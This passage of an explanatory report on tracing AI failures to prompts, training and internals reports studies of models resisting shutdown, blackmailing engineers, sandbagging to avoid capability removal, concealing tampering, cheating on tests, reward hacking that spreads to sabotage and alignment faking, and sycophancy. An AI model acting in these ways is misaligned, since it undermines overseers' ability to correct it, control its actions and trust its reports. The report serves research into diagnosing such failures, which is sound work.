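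Kimi's explanations depended on how the researchers asked for them. When Kimi had to justify its changes to the email, it mentioned protecting investors in 100% of the disclosing runs, legal compliance in 97% and ethics in 84%. When it had to rank its motives, it most often put human rights first. That ranking agrees with the results of the edited re-runs, without which nobody could have told which answer to believe.

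### Causes that act only in combination

Some of the changes mattered only when others were also made. In 1976 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman proposed a model of causation that helps explain this. In his model, a sufficient cause is a set of conditions that together guarantee an outcome, and each condition in the set is a component cause. A lit match and a gas leak together cause an explosion, and removing either one prevents it. But an outcome can have several sufficient causes. If a faulty switch is also sparking in the room, the gas will still explode without the match.

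Rothman's idea roughly applies to language models, although a complete set of conditions makes a failure more likely rather than certain. The sentence about the automated workflow raised Kimi's disclosure rate from 51% to 65% when the legal review described surveillance. It had an effect only in combination with the surveillance, because Kimi had nothing to disclose when the review was harmless. Shares of the blame can add up to more than 100% because some disclosures needed both the surveillance and the sentence. Removing the surveillance would prevent all of the disclosures, and removing the sentence would prevent about 22% of them (14 of the 65 points).

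The country may show the opposite pattern, in which either of two conditions is enough. Aditya and Gerson removed several other factors, then varied the country and a cue that the email misrepresented the company.

| | Myanmar | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation cue present | 18% | 13% |
| Misrepresentation cue removed | 19% | 3% |

Removing the cue alone made no difference and changing the country alone made little, but doing both almost eliminated disclosure. Aditya and Gerson infer that the country matters only when Kimi has no misrepresentation to object to. That fits Rothman's model well, though the numbers are small. The country's effect was 5 points with the cue and 16 without it. With about 100 runs in each condition, the 95% interval for that 11-point gap would run from −2 to 24.

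An investigator who removes one suspected factor at a time can therefore rule out all of them, even if two of them are each enough to cause the failure. Testing every combination would solve this, but six factors have 64 combinations, which means 6,400 runs at 100 runs each. It takes fewer runs to test each factor twice, once by removing it from the original prompt and once by adding it to a version with all the suspected factors removed. If a factor makes a difference only in the second test, something else in the original prompt was probably having the same effect.

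A program can also search for combinations. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) adapts a method that explains an automated decision by finding a small change that would have reversed it, such as asking for a loan $16,000 smaller. A language model writes whole texts and may write a different one each time, so there is no single decision to reverse. The adapted method therefore uses a classifier to score each output for one characteristic, such as toxicity, and searches for words, sentences or whole documents in the prompt that change how likely that characteristic is.

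Their program mostly replaces a part with underscores instead of deleting it, so the model can see that something was there. This choice matters because a prompt full of blanks is itself unusual. The search can also require many runs, since even a twenty-sentence prompt contains 190 pairs of sentences. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated the whole process of finding unexpected behaviour and testing explanations for it with edits.

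### Why DeepSeek R1 hid the tampering

In another of Aditya and Gerson's cases, a model takes a maths test and finds a note from an earlier instance of itself. According to the note, the earlier instance made the questions too easy, so that nobody could judge whether the model was fit for use in autonomous weapons. The model is then asked on a form whether it noticed anything suspicious. DeepSeek R1 answered "no" in 46.9% of runs.

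To check whether R1 had misunderstood the question, the researchers first tested a note in which the earlier instance had tampered with the test for fun. R1 concealed the tampering in only 1 of 86 runs, which shows that it could recognise the note as suspicious. In its written reasoning, R1 repeatedly made the point that "We are the same model, so we must be consistent", which suggested a different explanation for its other deception than the obvious one, an objection to weapons. When the researchers changed the note's author to a whistleblowing employee but kept the reason the same, R1's rate of deception fell to 7.4%. The same change reduced the other tested models' rates by half at most.

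If R1 found a note from itself more believable, its reasoning should have expressed more doubt about the employee's note, but the difference was small (16.6% of runs against 12.2%). Aditya and Gerson tentatively conclude that R1 was trying to be consistent with its earlier self.

They also edited R1's reasoning by resampling every sentence about the earlier instance until R1 wrote something else. Deception fell from 46.9% to 33.0%, so these sentences contributed, but this was only about a third of the fall from changing the note's author. The rest of the effect may have come from sentences the researchers did not remove, or from something that never appeared in the written reasoning. The effect also depended on the note's tone, and fell sharply when they deleted the line "I hope you understand why I did this". "Consistency" therefore reasonably summarises how R1 responded to this note, but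 it may not predict what R1 would do elsewhere.

Resampling from partway through a run can show when a failure became likely. In a third case, models had to guess a secret number from unreliable hints, and could cheat by reading the file that contained it. Kimi K2.5 cheated in 6 of 99 runs. When Aditya and Gerson kept the first paragraph of reasoning from one of those six runs and resampled everything after it, the model cheated in 25 of 29 resamples. That paragraph discussed the rules of the exercise, and the researchers found that early reasoning about the rules was correlated with more cheating in a related model.

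The failure rate was therefore 6% when runs started from the prompt and 86% when they started from the end of the first paragraph, so an investigator has to say which starting point a rate refers to. The starting point also limits which edits make sense. Suppose the invoice agent's notes halfway through the job repeat the five o'clock deadline. Deleting the deadline from the manager's prompt and resuming from those notes would make the deadline look harmless, because the agent would still see it in the notes.

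### Models that resisted shutdown

The best-known dispute over an edit began in 2025 with *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, by the AI safety group Palisade Research. Palisade gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 disabled or altered the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs so that it could finish the problems. When Palisade added an instruction to allow the shutdown, three OpenAI models still sometimes prevented shutdown, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied.

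Critics pointed out that the models had conflicting instructions, because a model that allowed the shutdown could not finish its task. Palisade then told the models to allow the shutdown even if they had not finished. One model, codex-mini, still prevented it in 47% of runs. Palisade also tested for something like a survival drive by adding a warning that the model would never run again, and resistance rose substantially in every model tested. Palisade cautioned that this warning was unrealistic and that the models had probably recognised it as fiction.

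Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) tested the conflicting instructions more thoroughly. The team built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition. To comply, Gemini had to ask for the next problem immediately after being told that this would trigger the shutdown.

| Condition | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| The prompt does not mention a shutdown | 7% |
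| The prompt tells Gemini to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| The prompt gives shutdown priority and tells Gemini to keep asking for problems | 100% |
| As above, and the shutdown will wipe and replace the model | 100% |
| Original prompt, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

This test is stricter than Palisade's. In the 93% of runs where Gemini failed it, the model often just tried to submit its answers early or save its work, rather than sabotage the shutdown. With the clearer prompts, o3 and o4-mini also complied fully in 500 runs. DeepMind concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive, though it did not rule out a mild preference for survival. In a small replication, BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* found that o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's prompt and in none of 100 with prompts modelled on DeepMind's.

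Palisade's later results were more mixed. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs without an instruction to allow it. With that instruction, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when it was told to put shutdown above "literally any other instruction". Thorstad, a philosopher, adds that the results come from one task that involved no serious harm, and that one model out of thirteen accounted for most of the problem.

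Palisade replied to DeepMind that it had never claimed the models had a survival drive, and agreed that a tendency to finish the task explained much of the behaviour. But it did not think ambiguity was the whole explanation, because moving the instruction to the system prompt, which OpenAI trains its models to prioritise, had made resistance more common. It also argued that, with so many possible prompts, a determined search can find one that stops any particular behaviour. How hard each side had to search therefore matters, and Palisade said it had found the original behaviour on about its second attempt.

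The two sides agree on most of the facts, but the edits cannot settle why Gemini resisted shutdown. Gemini may have been unsure which instruction took priority. Or, as a critic argued in the comments on DeepMind's post, models may work out that avoiding shutdown would help them finish the task but give an explicit order more weight. Both explanations predict that a clear order will stop the resistance, but they differ on what would happen when nobody has thought to give one. DeepMind itself warns that resistance could return in a modified environment. Developers can remove this trigger by stating priorities clearly, but they cannot tell from the result what disposition remains.

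### When an edit changes too much

It is hard to be sure that only the suspected cause changed. DeepMind's successful prompt put shutdown first and also told Gemini to keep asking for problems, because some runs had failed when Gemini tried to comply by doing nothing. The rise from 84% to 100% is the combined effect of these two changes.

An edit can also introduce a new cause while removing an old one. Kimi K2 Thinking cheated at the secret number task in 76.8% of runs when the prompt presented it as a serious assessment. Aditya and Gerson changed this to a casual guessing game, and the rate fell to 56.5%. But the model's reasoning also treated the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick more often, which probably encouraged cheating. Presenting the task as an assessment may therefore have raised the cheating rate by more than the 20 points they measured.

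Some edits fail to change what they target. In another test, a document warned that any model scoring above 50% in arithmetic would have its abilities removed instead of being deployed. R1 deliberately scored low in 60.5% of runs, and its reasoning suggested that it thought the user wanted this. Adding a sentence that said the aim was to measure its maximum ability only lowered the rate to 34.9%. In the transcripts, R1 noted the new sentence but gave more weight to the document. Without reading them, an investigator could have concluded that much of the behaviour was self-preservation. When the researchers rewrote the document so that it no longer looked like an instruction, the rate fell to 4.2%.

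The hardest side effect to control is a change in how much the model suspects a test. Models may behave differently when a situation looks artificial, and almost any edit can make it look more or less so. In DeepMind's runs where Gemini did not comply with the instruction to allow shutdown, its reasoning included speculation in 89% of cases about whether the warning was part of the challenge. If a clearer prompt also makes the exercise look less like a puzzle, some of its effect may come from that.

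Aditya and Gerson checked for this in the funding-email case. Kimi mentioned a possible test in fewer than 10% of runs, and the disclosure rates were nearly the same with and without such a mention. The researchers left the runs that had one out of their analysis. This is reassuring, but Kimi may have responded to signs of a test without writing about them. Leaving runs out because of something that happened after the edit can also create the same selection bias as studying only runs with support tickets. It is safer to report the results with and without those runs.

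Reading the edited transcripts catches many bad edits, as it did with R1, but only when the problem appears in the written reasoning. Neutral edits of similar length show how much the rate changes from rewording alone, but they can't reveal a side effect of the real edit's meaning. An investigator can also target one factor with several different edits. If removing the five o'clock deadline, moving it to next week and saying that a delay is fine all prevent the deletions, urgency is a much better explanation than any quirk of one sentence. But all three edits may also suggest that someone will be available to answer questions, and if that is what matters, the results will wrongly point to urgency.

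Predicting the results of new edits is a harder test of an explanation, because one that merely fits the old results will often fail. Aditya and Gerson suggest prediction as a measure of how well they understand a behaviour. They would have little confidence in predicting how DeepSeek v3.2 would respond to new combinations of author and reason in the tampering note, because its response depended on both.

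No one can check these methods against the true reason for a model's action, so *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper from the same project, takes agreement between independent experiments as its standard of evidence. By that standard, it found that Kimi K2 Thinking takes shortcuts because of a real tendency to avoid effort. The experiments found no sign that the model treats those shortcuts as going against the user's wishes, but confounds could have hidden it, so the paper could not settle that question with confidence.

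Many of these problems come from invented scenarios. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (2026) warns that if a test contains conflicting instructions or nudges, an investigation will often find those instead of the model's motives. Nobody designed a real incident to provoke a failure, and any conflicting instructions in it are part of what the company needs to find. But the engineer who re-runs the invoice job still has to use a copied database and simulated replies from any outside service, and the model may respond to the ways these differ from the originals.

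## Can a failure be traced to training without reading the model's internals?

When an engineer re-runs the invoice job with and without the deadline, both sets of runs use the same model with the same training, so comparing them can't reveal where in training its tendency to delete things came from. Finding that out requires comparing models with different training on the same prompts. This can be done without knowing what any weight does, but it takes access to those models or the means to train them.

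### Comparing stages of training

Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Running the same prompts on each checkpoint shows when a behaviour appeared. Outsiders can do this with OLMo 2 because the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released the model's checkpoints and training data.

In Goodfire's 2026 study *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri compared two of these checkpoints. One came from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The other came from the next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model learns to favour the accepted answer in each pair over the rejected one. Both checkpoints always refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)", the earlier checkpoint still always refused,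 but the later one complied in 95% of runs. The researchers found the trigger by editing the prompt, and comparing the checkpoints showed that the behaviour emerged during DPO.

A behaviour that appears in one stage of training may be partly caused by an earlier stage. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) studied models that learned to cheat on programming tests. If as few as 1% of the examples a model imitated contained cheating, the cheating could resurface during later reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scores well. An investigator who looked only at when cheating became common might blame the reinforcement learning and leave the bad examples in place.

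### Retraining with one ingredient changed

Controlled retraining can test a particular ingredient. The developer repeats the training from a checkpoint, leaves out a suspect set of examples S, and keeps everything else the same. Then

effect of S = P(failure | do(train with S)) − P(failure | do(train without S))

Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two models trained on the same data can behave differently. It therefore takes several training runs to learn what one part of the training does in general.

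The cost depends on how early the ingredient entered training. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), training Ai2's next large model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Post-training took about nine of those days, including several attempts at each stage. That would come to roughly $440,000 if it used every chip. Developers already spend much more on experiments than on the final model. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) puts the development of the Olmo 3 series at 6.85 million chip-hours, compared with 1.49 million for the final runs.

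Repeating all of pre-training is affordable for small models. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* to test whether training text about AI affects how a model behaves. They trained four models with 6.9 billion weights each, at about 20,000 H100-hours per model ($40,000 at the same price), and varied only the text about AI. Each model then answered thousands of questions that offered a choice between a good and a bad action in an invented situation. The added documents described situations like those in some of the questions but not the others.

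| Text about AI in pre-training | Bad choices, situations like those in the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| The usual amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Usual amount, plus documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Usual amount, plus documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Each row represents only one model, so the small gap between 45% and 51% could be due to chance in training, but the fall to 9% is much harder to explain that way. After identical post-training, the model trained on extra documents about bad AI made fewer bad choices than the model trained on the usual text. The effect of training data can therefore reverse in later stages of training, so an investigator has to continue the retraining through to the finished model.

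### The update that flattered users

OpenAI was in a position to run such tests after the GPT-4o update of April 2025, but its published explanation relies on other evidence. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began restoring the previous version three days later.

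The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It thinks the ratings probably made the flattery worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI also saw memory increase flattery in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

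OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured flattery. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The user trial was poorly suited to catching flattery because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, which the new reward had trained the model to get. Flattery would therefore have helped the model pass. The heart-drug trial avoided this mistake by counting deaths instead of extra heartbeats.

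Since the previous version gave more balanced answers, something in the update was very probably responsible, but which change it was remains conjecture. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". Each had looked beneficial individually, but testing changes one at a time can't reveal a fault that only appears when two are combined. OpenAI could have found out which changes were necessary by retraining the full update several times, leaving out a different change each time, but it did not report doing this.

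OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins by the company's models to a reward used in training. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in other responses. OpenAI then compared answers that contained creature words with answers to the same training task that did not. The reward designed for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. As mentions rose during training when the prompt asked for that personality, they rose in nearly the same proportion when it did not.

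This is good observational evidence, drawn entirely from outputs and reward scores. Mentions of creatures fell when OpenAI withdrew the personality, but that is weak evidence that the habit came from training, because the withdrawal removed the prompt that triggered the habit without changing the model. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. Comparing models trained with and without that reward would settle whether it caused the habit, but OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

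### The same code with a different request

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They fine-tuned models, meaning they trained finished models further on a small dataset, and varied what the dataset contained. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the three versions.

| Dataset | The user's request | The assistant's answer | Broad misbehaviour in the original tests |
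|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary help with code | Insecure code, without a warning | Yes |
| Secure | The same | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching | The same insecure code | No |

After training on the insecure dataset, GPT-4o praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because narrow training produces broad misbehaviour. The original paper's best-known rate of misaligned answers, about 20%, came from eight questions the researchers picked afterwards to show the effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on the 48 questions they had chosen in advance.

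The educational dataset is the most informative control. Its answers contain the same insecure code, so the code alone cannot account for the broad misbehaviour. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on this dataset also write insecure code about as often as the others. They had therefore learned the narrow habit without the broad one. Betley and colleagues hypothesised that a legitimate request gives the model an innocent explanation for the code, and other researchers have since linked the effect to features in models' activations. The difference between the datasets was clear without the hypothesis or the activation research.

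It is less clear how far the finding generalises. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only 2 of the 12 open models they tested became misaligned in both training runs, and those two each had more than 200 billion weights. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, at least one checkpoint had learned at least 90% of the insecure-code task and showed no statistically significant misalignment. They conclude that developers can avoid the problem by stopping training early. This is promising, but a small effect can easily fail to reach significance.

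The educational control was also less clean than it first seemed. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on that dataset, it answered ordinary questions normally but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt resembled the training data. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect (0.3%). They also trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. It gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked for an answer as code. A developer who diluted suspect data like this and tested only with ordinary questions would wrongly conclude that the dilution had removed the misalignment.

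### When cheating in training spreads

The insecure code was written for an experiment, but reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by cheating, can arise in normal training. For example, a model might make a program exit before its tests run. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues of models that learned to reward hack in the company's coding exercises. Jose and Stastny (2026) summarise the result in *Shallow Beliefs*. The models went on to sabotage safety research, pretend to be aligned and reason about harmful goals. When Anthropic added an instruction to the training prompts that presented reward hacking as acceptable, models still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. As with the educational code, the behaviour in training stayed much the same and only its context changed.

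Jose and Stastny reproduced this in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that honest solutions would fail, and told the model about two ways to cheat. They trained five models in each condition. The models that learned to cheat became clearly more misaligned, while models trained on a version without the loopholes did not. A third group received an added instruction that included "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". This group also cheated, but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat.

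Jose and Stastny then tried giving the model the same message before the reinforcement learning, through about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking, even under challenge. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. The four runs with documents scored 0.37 to 0.55, and the five without them 0.25 to 0.36. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, and only one puts the four highest scores together, so

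p = 1/126 ≈ 0.008

The model's stated opinion of reward hacking was therefore a poor predictor of how learning to cheat would change it. Asking the model about its training can't replace retraining it.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes another, less successful replication, done at the UK AI Security Institute with two families of open models. Most of the models learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour varied greatly. It averaged 12.8% across the tests in one run of a small Olmo model, while the largest GPT-OSS model showed little increase in one setting and a decrease in another. According to Jose and Stastny, Golechha and colleagues also found no measurable benefit from the added instruction. Golechha and colleagues lacked the details of Anthropic's training and had no access to Claude's weights,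 so they could test only whether the result holds elsewhere, not whether Anthropic was right about its own models.

### Ranking the training examples

In these experiments, the researchers already suspected a cause. A developer who doesn't must search a huge dataset for the examples that contributed to the failure. Training-data attribution ranks examples by how much each contributed to a behaviour. Ideally, an example's score would be the fall in the failure rate after retraining without it. But OLMo 2's DPO data contain 378,000 pairs of answers, so this would take 378,000 retrainings, and most would change almost nothing because other pairs have the same effect on the model. Attribution methods therefore estimate the ranking, and the developer tests it by removing or relabelling the top examples together and retraining.

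The ranking can also be done from text alone. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) did this for Tülu 3, another open model from Ai2. A language model described the features of every training prompt and answer. A program then took a bad answer, found the 1,000 training answers most like it, and counted which features their prompts shared. For example, Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unwanted code when a question used formal words, and 85% of the training examples containing "elucidate" came from a single coding dataset.

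Murray and colleagues tested another suspected link by retraining. Tülu 3 denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Its training data included about 250 examples that corrected false claims in the same format, such as a question about when James Watt invented the aeroplane. The researchers trained models with different numbers of these examples and of examples that accepted true claims. Removing examples that corrected false claims made the false denials rarer, as did adding examples that accepted true ones. This is Hill's gradient, with the researchers controlling the amount of exposure. However, their retraining left out the reinforcement learning that the released model went through.

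In the OLMo 2 study, Goodfire compared three ways of ranking the pairs that might have taught the model to comply with harmful requests.

| Ranking method | What it looks for in a pair | Internals needed | Cost of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | A difference in activations like the one between complying and refusing | Activations | About $30, once built |
| Gradient-based | A push on the weights towards complying | Weights | About $320 |
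| Language model as judge | An accepted answer more harmful than the rejected one | None | About $500 |

Goodfire removed the 30,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest and repeated DPO, which cut harmful answers by 63%. Using the other rankings to remove pairs also reduced harmful answers, and worked better than using the probe when Goodfire removed the fewest pairs. In many of the top pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Swapping those labels cut harmful answers by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics. The failure can be traced further back to how Ai2 labelled the pairs, which was to have GPT-4o grade the answers and accept whichever scored highest.

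Goodfire also removed every pair that included an answer from any of four language models, out of the 20 that had written the data. This cut harmful answers by 84%, but each way of ranking the data gave a different set of four, and Goodfire found that one set worked best. Removing these pairs is a useful remedy but weak evidence that those four models were especially responsible for the harmful answers.

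The probe and the gradient method need access to the model's internals, but noticing the behaviour, comparing the checkpoints, ranking the data with a judge and retraining do not. Even when the ranking came from activations, a change in behaviour after retraining confirmed it. Access to internals reduced the compute needed for the search and, when removing large amounts of training data, made it more accurate.

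### Possible and actual origins

Outsiders can do some of this work without access to a model's weights. Dubiński and colleagues, for example, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's paid interface. But such experiments show what extra training can do to a model, while a company that wants to know why an agent deleted its invoices needs to know what the original training did. Only the developer can find that out by experiment, unless it has released the data and checkpoints, as Ai2 does. The developer may not succeed either. Anthropic's search after the 2026 break-ins was inconclusive.

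Anthropic had more success tracing an earlier failure. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations. The safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, other training might have generalised harmfully, or the safety training might have had a gap that left the model to act like the AI characters it had read about. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible, since nearly all the safety training consisted of conversations without tools.

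Much of their evidence comes from remedies. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of resisting similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, while examples that also explained the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%. But a remedy can work even if its absence didn't cause the problem, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. Examples of good behaviour might suppress blackmail whatever caused it.

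Two other findings bear more directly on the cause. Misbehaviour fell during reinforcement learning, which counts against the idea that the model was learning it at this stage. Kutasov and colleagues also added tools to the existing safety exercises and varied the system prompts, but left the users' requests unchanged. Misbehaviour fell substantially even though the tools were of no use for those requests, as the gap explanation predicts.

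## What do interpretability tools show about a failure?

The gap in safety training that Kutasov and colleagues identified may explain why Claude models were disposed to blackmail engineers, but not what happens inside a model between reading an engineer's email and writing the threat. Researchers study those steps with interpretability tools. Some tools read a model's internals while it runs as usual, and others change the internals so that researchers can see whether the behaviour changes too. Reading the internals can help predict a behaviour without showing what causes it, just as a blood test can show that someone is likely to fall ill without showing why.

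### Reading activations

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and at each token each layer produces an activation, a list of thousands of numbers. A probe is the simplest way to read one. Researchers collect activations from examples with known labels, such as runs where the model complied with a harmful request and runs where it refused, and fit a formula that tells them apart:

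score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The a's are the numbers in the activation. The w's and b are fixed numbers, chosen to make the score high for one label and low for the other. Goodfire used a probe to rank OLMo 2's training data. A probe can find only what somebody thought to label. It can show that an activation contains some information, but not that the model uses it. For example, a probe might detect from an agent's activations that it is Friday, even if the day doesn't affect anything the agent does.

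Sparse autoencoders need no labels. Researchers turned to them because many neurons seemed to have several unrelated jobs. Cammarata recalls the most famous one, in an image model, which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few items in a large dictionary:

activation ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

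Each d is a direction (a fixed pattern of numbers) that researchers call a feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is active. Training pushes nearly all of the f's to zero for any one token, so a feature tends to respond to something specific. A person or another model then reads the passages that activate the feature most and gives it a name, which is an interpretation and can be wrong.

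Natural-language autoencoders produce sentences instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. They measured success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

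The autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8 at rebuilding activations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the mean activation every time. This score doesn't measure whether a description is true or even readable. The descriptions are readable mainly because the researchers first trained both models on ordinary summaries of text.

These readings helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, Russian appeared in the descriptions well before the answer began, and they suggested that the model had fixed on Russian as the user's first language. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" in the prompt to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data, and later found examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers were still in the original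 language. The researchers got the idea from the reading, but most of the evidence for it came from editing the prompt and searching the training data. Retraining without those examples would be a stronger test.

### From a marker to an experiment

A biomarker is a measurable sign of disease, and only some biomarkers contribute to the disease. LDL cholesterol helps cause heart attacks. Levels of C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation, are also higher in people who later have heart attacks, but people whose genes raise their levels do not get more heart disease.

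Suppose a feature that researchers have named "urgency" is active whenever the invoice agent deletes records. The feature may help cause the deletions. Or the deadline may activate the feature and cause the deletions in some other way, in which case suppressing the feature would not prevent them. The feature may also become active late, as a sign that earlier steps have already made a deletion likely.

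The timing of a reading can sometimes help explain a failure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although its instructions told it to report results accurately. The readings mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers took them as a sign that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. A separate method, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output, indicated that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that more than on the tool.

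Interventions are a more direct test, and three are common. Ablation removes a component, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average. Steering adds a multiple of a direction d to the activations a, giving a + αd, where α is the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from whatever the direction represents. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another.

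To patch the invoice agent, an engineer needs two prompts that differ only in the suspected cause, such as "live by five o'clock" and "live by next month". Let a* be the activation at a particular layer and word when there is no urgent deadline. The engineer runs the urgent prompt, replaces that one activation with a*, and lets the run continue. Then

patching effect = P(deletion | deadline) − P(deletion | deadline, do(a = a*))

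share of the deadline's effect = patching effect / [P(deletion | deadline) − P(deletion | no deadline)]

In the earlier re-runs, the agent deleted invoices 70% of the time with the deadline and 7% without it. If patching one layer lowers the rate to 30%, that layer's share of the deadline's effect is (0.70 − 0.30) / (0.70 − 0.07), or about 63%. Much of the deadline's influence apparently passes through that layer. Shares for different layers can add up to more than 100%, for the same reason that the shares for the causes of Kimi's disclosures could. The engineer has to know that the deadline matters before starting, because patching can locate the effect of an edit inside the model but can't reveal a trigger that nobody has thought to edit.

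### The toxic persona

OpenAI researchers used both readings and interventions to study emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training on insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) began *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by showing that GPT-4o also becomes broadly misaligned when it learns to give bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. They then looked for what these misaligned models had in common internally.

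Wang and colleagues' sparse autoencoder had 2.1 million features. They ran the original and retrained models on 44 questions, kept about 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, and steered GPT-4o with each in turn. Ten stood out for making it misbehave. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally dubious characters and to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that ask the model to play such a character. Adding this feature made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it made the misaligned models misbehave less.

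Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) obtained similar results in four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and brought the rate of such answers in misaligned models nearly back to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found many stories about villains and domination. Like Goodfire's ranking of training examples before any retraining, this search identifies plausible sources but doesn't establish that a model trained without those stories would lack the features.

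In pre-training, a model learns to continue text by all sorts of characters, some of them wicked. The result suggests that training on insecure code or bad advice, which are more likely to come from a wicked character, strengthens that character as a whole, including traits unrelated to code. This mechanism would also explain why the educational dataset did much less harm.

The ten features probably look stronger than they are, because Wang and colleagues picked them from a large search by their effect on the same 44 questions they used to measure misalignment. The main finding is unlikely to be luck, though, since the features also worked in several separately trained models. No single feature reproduced the whole failure. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, and none of the misaligned models behaved quite like a model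 steered with a single feature.

The toxic persona feature was a sensitive biomarker. It became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the models still scored 0% for misalignment. The score rose above zero only in mixtures with 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Either the increase in activity at 5% was a false alarm or the test missed some misalignment. The second explanation is plausible because GPT-4o trained on diluted insecure code also seemed safe until Dubiński and colleagues asked it to answer as code.

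Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case. They already knew about the misbehaviour, could reproduce it without much sampling, and could compare the model before and after a short period of training. A company investigating a single incident, such as a deleted database, usually has none of these advantages.

### Desperation under pressure

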